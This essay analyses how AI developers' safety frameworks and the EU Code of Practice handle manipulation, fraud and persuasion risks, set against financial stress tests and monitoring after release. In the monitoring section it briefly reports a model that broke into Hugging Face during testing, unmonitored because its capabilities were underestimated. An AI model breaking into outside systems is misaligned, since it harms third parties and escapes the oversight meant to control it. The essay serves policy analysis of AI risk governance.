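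In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework. From then on, it tracked a capability only if the risk met five criteria:

1. Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could reach OpenAI's very high threshold for deaths, injuries or economic damage.
4. Net new: nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
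5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly put it right.

OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit these criteria, but did not say which ones it failed. The fifth criterion explains the decision better than severity or measurability, since opinions can take months to change and often change back. OpenAI's sentence also refers to the definition of severe harm, which suggests severity, but the 2023 framework already set the financial threshold at hundreds of billions of dollars and still included persuasion. Measurability is a weaker explanation because OpenAI had been measuring persuasion for more than a year.

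OpenAI also has a list of research categories for risks that don't yet meet the criteria but might later. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to that list and left persuasion off it. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that some safety experts praised the new framework's clearer risk categories, while others criticised the removal of persuasion.

According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would instead handle persuasion by restricting political campaigning with its tools, investigating misuse, and setting rules in the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026 to emphasize honesty and human agency, among other values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, according to OpenAI, its current models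 don't yet fully follow the new version.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* brought persuasion back in 2026 as "harmful manipulation". OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and describes three tiers of capability for each. It still treats manipulation as exploratory and gives no estimate or tiers for it.

OpenAI may not resume tracking persuasion when it rewrites its main framework. Constantin reported that OpenAI announced the rewrite in August 2026, citing Astra's cyber capability and the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither is a reason to track persuasion.

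### Naming a risk, testing for it and acting on the result

A developer can name a risk in its framework and test for it by measuring what a model can do, but the results affect the release only if the developer says in advance which ones would delay or restrict the model. This commitment matters most when the developer is in a hurry, because without it the developer can always decide afterwards that a worrying score was acceptable.

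A developer can test a model extensively for a risk without having a rule for how the results affect its release. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, lists 58 hacking challenges in five areas that Anthropic had used to test a model, plus several larger exercises. But Anthropic had no formal threshold for cyberattacks at the time, so no score would have automatically triggered stronger safeguards.

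OpenAI's rule for cyberattacks is stricter. A model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. When Astra reached Critical in September 2026, OpenAI said the model required stronger safeguards. OpenAI's current documents set no such levels for manipulation, so no manipulation test result could trigger a similar requirement.

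Even a formal threshold leaves room for judgement. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group interprets the results and recommends what to do, and the company's leaders can reject its advice.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has gone further than OpenAI on manipulation. In September 2025, it introduced a "critical capability level" for manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025), and its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps that level. A model reaches it if people could use the model to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Only harm beyond what people could cause without generative AI counts.

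Staff also set a lower "alert threshold" for each critical level, meant to warn them before a model reaches it. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, and Google continued to add safeguards. If a model reaches the critical level for manipulation, the company has to write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It can't release the model to the public until internal reviewers agree.

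So a manipulation test can delay a release at Google DeepMind, at least under its written policy. But the company calls this level exploratory too, and it gives no numerical threshold for "severe". The reviewers may also consider whether a competitor has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the document, welcomes several of the changes but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

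The 2026 version added lower levels for significant but not severe harm. These levels cover weapons and AI systems that might undermine human control, but not manipulation. A model that made smear campaigns much more effective without causing severe harm would therefore not reach any level.

Google DeepMind (2026) describes its manipulation tests, which use human participants. Researchers record people's attitudes, then randomly assign them to material without AI, a model explicitly steered towards manipulation, or a model without that explicit steering. Afterwards, the researchers measure attitudes again, observe participants' behaviour, and explain the study to them. They assess both efficacy (whether the model changes people's beliefs or behaviour) and propensity (how often it tries to manipulate them).

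A model might rarely manipulate anyone unprompted but do so very effectively for a fraudster who asks, so the tendency to manipulate and the ability to do it are different dangers. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind explains that its framework focuses on the harm that results from manipulation, including economic and societal harm. Manipulating someone into a good decision would therefore not count, even though it wrongs the person.

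### Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the EU Code

Anthropic said in its 2024 safety policy that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but that it did not understand this capability well enough to make commitments about it. The framework it published in December 2025 to comply with California's law covered cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. The company does look for influence operations after it releases models, and has published a report on nine of them.

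Meta's framework from February 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Unusually, it listed widespread economic damage from large-scale, long-running scams among the catastrophic outcomes that cyber capabilities could cause. Meta said it would not release a model that significantly helped someone bring about one of its listed outcomes until safeguards had reduced the risk. This commitment is closer to a rule against mass fraud than anything in OpenAI's two frameworks.

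xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation alongside weapons and cyberattacks. But the framework that xAI adopted two months later gives no figures for its severity thresholds, so an outsider can't tell what result would delay a model.

The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to assess four named risks: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Companies should also look for other risks, including those to economic security and democratic processes. For each of the four named risks, a company has to set measurable risk tiers, test the model, and go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. OpenAI presents its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the public summary of how it complies, but the framework has no tiers for manipulation, which is hard to reconcile with that requirement.

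OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still meet their duties under the AI Act, but they can propose another way of doing so.

| Framework | Names manipulation | Commits to testing before release | Says which result would hold up a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2026 | Yes | No | No |
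| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, at an exploratory level |
| Anthropic, December 2025 | No | No | No |
| Meta, February 2025 | Only large-scale scams | For scams | For scams |
| xAI, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Not in figures |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Yes | Leaves the company to set the tiers |

### Financial regulators

Financial regulators start with a shock rather than its cause. In a stress test, a central bank assumes a shock, such as a deep recession, and calculates whether each bank would survive the losses. The size of the loss matters more than its cause, so the method works as well for a shock caused by AI agents as for one caused by a property crash.

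Regulators seldom test AI models themselves and usually leave testing to the firms they supervise. EU rules require investment firms to test trading algorithms before using them. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is a partial exception, because in 2025 it started a programme in which firms try out AI systems under its guidance. Federal Reserve economists tested language models for herding, but this was research, and no firm had to pass their experiment before using a model.

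Developers test one model outside a market, while regulators test markets that don't include the model, so either group could miss that a thousand copies of it would all sell the same bond after the same announcement. A joint test could find this before release by putting many copies into a simulated market with realistic borrowing and giving them all the same news.

### Four cases under the rules

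Four hypothetical cases show where the rules would apply:

- **Fraud.** A gang uses AI to cheat 600,000 people out of $2,000 each, for a total of $1.2 billion.
- **Deposit run.** Customers' AI agents empty a bank after true but alarming news. Every agent stays within its permissions.
- **Smear.** Someone uses forged recordings and invented accusers to ruin a national charity.
- **Flooded agency.** Honest people use chatbots to send a benefits office more valid appeals than its staff can handle.

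| Case | Developers' frameworks | EU Code of Practice | Rule most likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Meta's scam outcome; perhaps Google DeepMind's manipulation level | Probably manipulation | Fraud law and banks' payment checks |
| Deposit run | None | Perhaps as a risk to economic security | Banking rules and central bank lending |
| Smear | OpenAI names it but sets no tier; probably too small for Google DeepMind | Manipulation, if it targets a large population | Defamation law and bans on the accounts involved |
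| Flooded agency | None | Perhaps as a risk to society as a whole | The agency's own procedures |

The frauds together exceed the $1 billion threshold in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, but they probably don't count as a single incident, as the framework requires. They come to at most 0.6% of the economic damage that OpenAI's main framework treats as severe. Fraud law applies to all of them, but police rarely have time to pursue a $2,000 theft across a border. Investigators have a good reason to act only after someone has connected thousands of complaints.

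OpenAI's category for loss of control includes theft by a model, but an agent that moves its owner's savings with permission hasn't stolen anything. Banking rules apply to a bank run whatever started it, but the main international rule on liquid assets requires banks to hold enough for 30 days of stress and assumes that only some depositors leave. A bank that fully complied could still fail in a run that lasted minutes.

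OpenAI's definition of manipulation covers a smear campaign against a charity if the campaign is a coordinated attempt to influence public opinion, but it might not if the attacker only needs to convince the charity's three largest donors. Defamation law covers both cases, but it can't help until the charity identifies the attacker, and the charity may have closed by then.

The case of the agency flooded with letters is the hardest to fit into any framework, because nobody has done anything wrong. But if a campaign had sent the letters in stolen names, that would usually be illegal and might count as an attempt to undermine democratic processes.

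Better tests of manipulation would help with the fraud and the smear, where the model's skill at deceiving people affects the loss, but not with the run or the appeals, which could happen even with honest models.

### The argument for putting physical harm first

Death is irreversible, but non-physical harms can sometimes be undone or compensated. A bank can sometimes recall a payment, a court can order compensation, and a voter who was persuaded can change her mind again. The worst case is also much worse for biological weapons than for fraud, since a new pathogen could kill millions of people. If a developer can prepare properly for only a few dangers, it makes sense to start with the irreversible ones.

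Tests for weapons are also clearer. OpenAI divides making a biological weapon into five stages, from the idea to the release, and checks whether a model can solve the problems at each stage. Experts largely agree on the right answers. By contrast, a model's persuasiveness depends on the audience, the topic and, as the contest with champion debaters showed, even the length of its messages.

But this advantage is smaller than it looks. OpenAI describes its automated tests as proxies. A model that answers laboratory questions well may still be unable to help a beginner grow anything, and nobody can ethically run the full experiment. Persuasion researchers can measure something close to the real outcome, such as whether people sign a petition or donate money.

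The other main argument is that institutions already exist to deal with non-physical harms. Police and banks work on fraud, deposit insurance discourages runs, and central banks can lend to a bank in trouble. Google DeepMind gives similar reasons for not demanding costlier security against large-scale manipulation, saying that society has defences against it and that the harm happens more slowly. For a new pathogen, by contrast, OpenAI says society has few safeguards.

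Google DeepMind's reasoning has limited practical effect, because the company recommends the same level of protection against model theft for manipulation risks as for weapons and cyberattack risks.

### The argument against

Small financial losses can add up to as much expected harm as a mass-casualty attack. Suppose AI adds $10 billion a year to fraud. The US Department of Transportation values a life at $13 million, so this loss is equivalent to about 770 deaths a year. An AI-assisted attack that kills 100,000 people would have the same expected harm if its yearly chance were one in 130. The fraud would do more expected harm than the attack if that chance were one in 1,000, and less if it were one in 50.

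Nobody knows that chance to within a factor of ten, so comparing average losses can't settle the argument. People whose priority is avoiding the worst outcome will still put weapons first, but anyone who ranks dangers by expected loss can't dismiss fraud just because each case is small.

Trust also recovers slowly. A bank can refund a stolen payment in a week, but a benefits office that wrongly refused thousands of people may need years to persuade them to apply again. The existence of an institution is weak evidence that it can handle these harms. Fraud has been illegal for centuries, yet it still costs Americans billions of dollars a year.

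The strongest objection is probably that society needs working institutions to survive physical dangers. Suppose an epidemic kills 50,000 people if most of the public follows a health agency's advice, and 80,000 if a disinformation campaign has already discredited the agency. Manipulation causes the extra 30,000 deaths, but a test for biological weapons would never detect it. Bales describes this kind of interaction, in which one harm affects society's ability to handle others. The interaction also weakens the argument from existing institutions, because those institutions are among the targets.

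On balance, weapons should still have the strictest release rules, because their worst case is much worse and nobody can undo it. But that doesn't justify leaving other dangers without a risk level. OpenAI already grades cyberattacks, which can cause purely financial damage, so it has no general reason to reserve risk levels for physical harm.

### Monitoring after release or testing before it

OpenAI says it treats manipulation differently because many manipulation risks, such as influence operations, are best handled by measures like monitoring after release, rather than by evaluating the model beforehand.

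For influence operations, monitoring how a model is used is generally more informative than testing the model. A request for one article about trade policy looks harmless, and only the pattern of use shows that the same customer has ordered thousands for a network of fake news sites. The operations that developers have caught mostly failed because they didn't find an audience, which no test of the model would have predicted. Monitoring can also reveal tricks that testers never imagined.

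Monitoring works much less well for some other kinds of manipulation. A developer can't watch a model that runs on someone else's computer, and OpenAI itself released two such models in August 2025. Once people have downloaded one, the developer can't take it back, so testing before release is its only chance to find the danger. Even with a hosted model, the developer sees the conversation but usually not the damage, and a forged memo to a foreign minister might look like a writing exercise.

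Monitoring can also come too late, for instance if it uncovers a campaign only after the vote.

According to Constantin, OpenAI now requires monitoring that checks every token (a word or part of a word) in its most capable training runs and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, which takes about 20% more computing. But OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do. That failure happened during testing and did not involve persuasion, but a company that doesn't know how persuasive its model is could make the same mistake when it decides how closely to watch political conversations.

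Cost isn't a good reason to skip the test. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model shifts opinions by at least $d$ points more than the old one on a 100-point scale. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of people it needs in each group is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of people's answers. If $\sigma$ is 25 points and $d$ is 2, the developer needs 2,450 people per group. At $5 each, the whole experiment would cost about $25,000, which is trivial compared with the cost of training a leading model. It could use the same topics and the same instructions every time, so that the results stay comparable.

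"Country-wide change agent" was a poor threshold because no experiment can produce one. A better threshold would be based on how the model compares with trained human persuaders, or how often it gets people to take a costly action such as sending money to a stranger. The developer could still release a model that scored high, but could be required to check the identity of bulk users, limit automated political messaging or keep the model's weights private.

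OpenAI combines testing and monitoring for other risks. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes layers of protection that include containment during research, testing and close monitoring during internal use, and safeguards against misuse after release. The same system could cover manipulation. Monitoring would provide most of the protection against influence operations, while tests before release would matter more for scams, private impersonation and any model that people can download.
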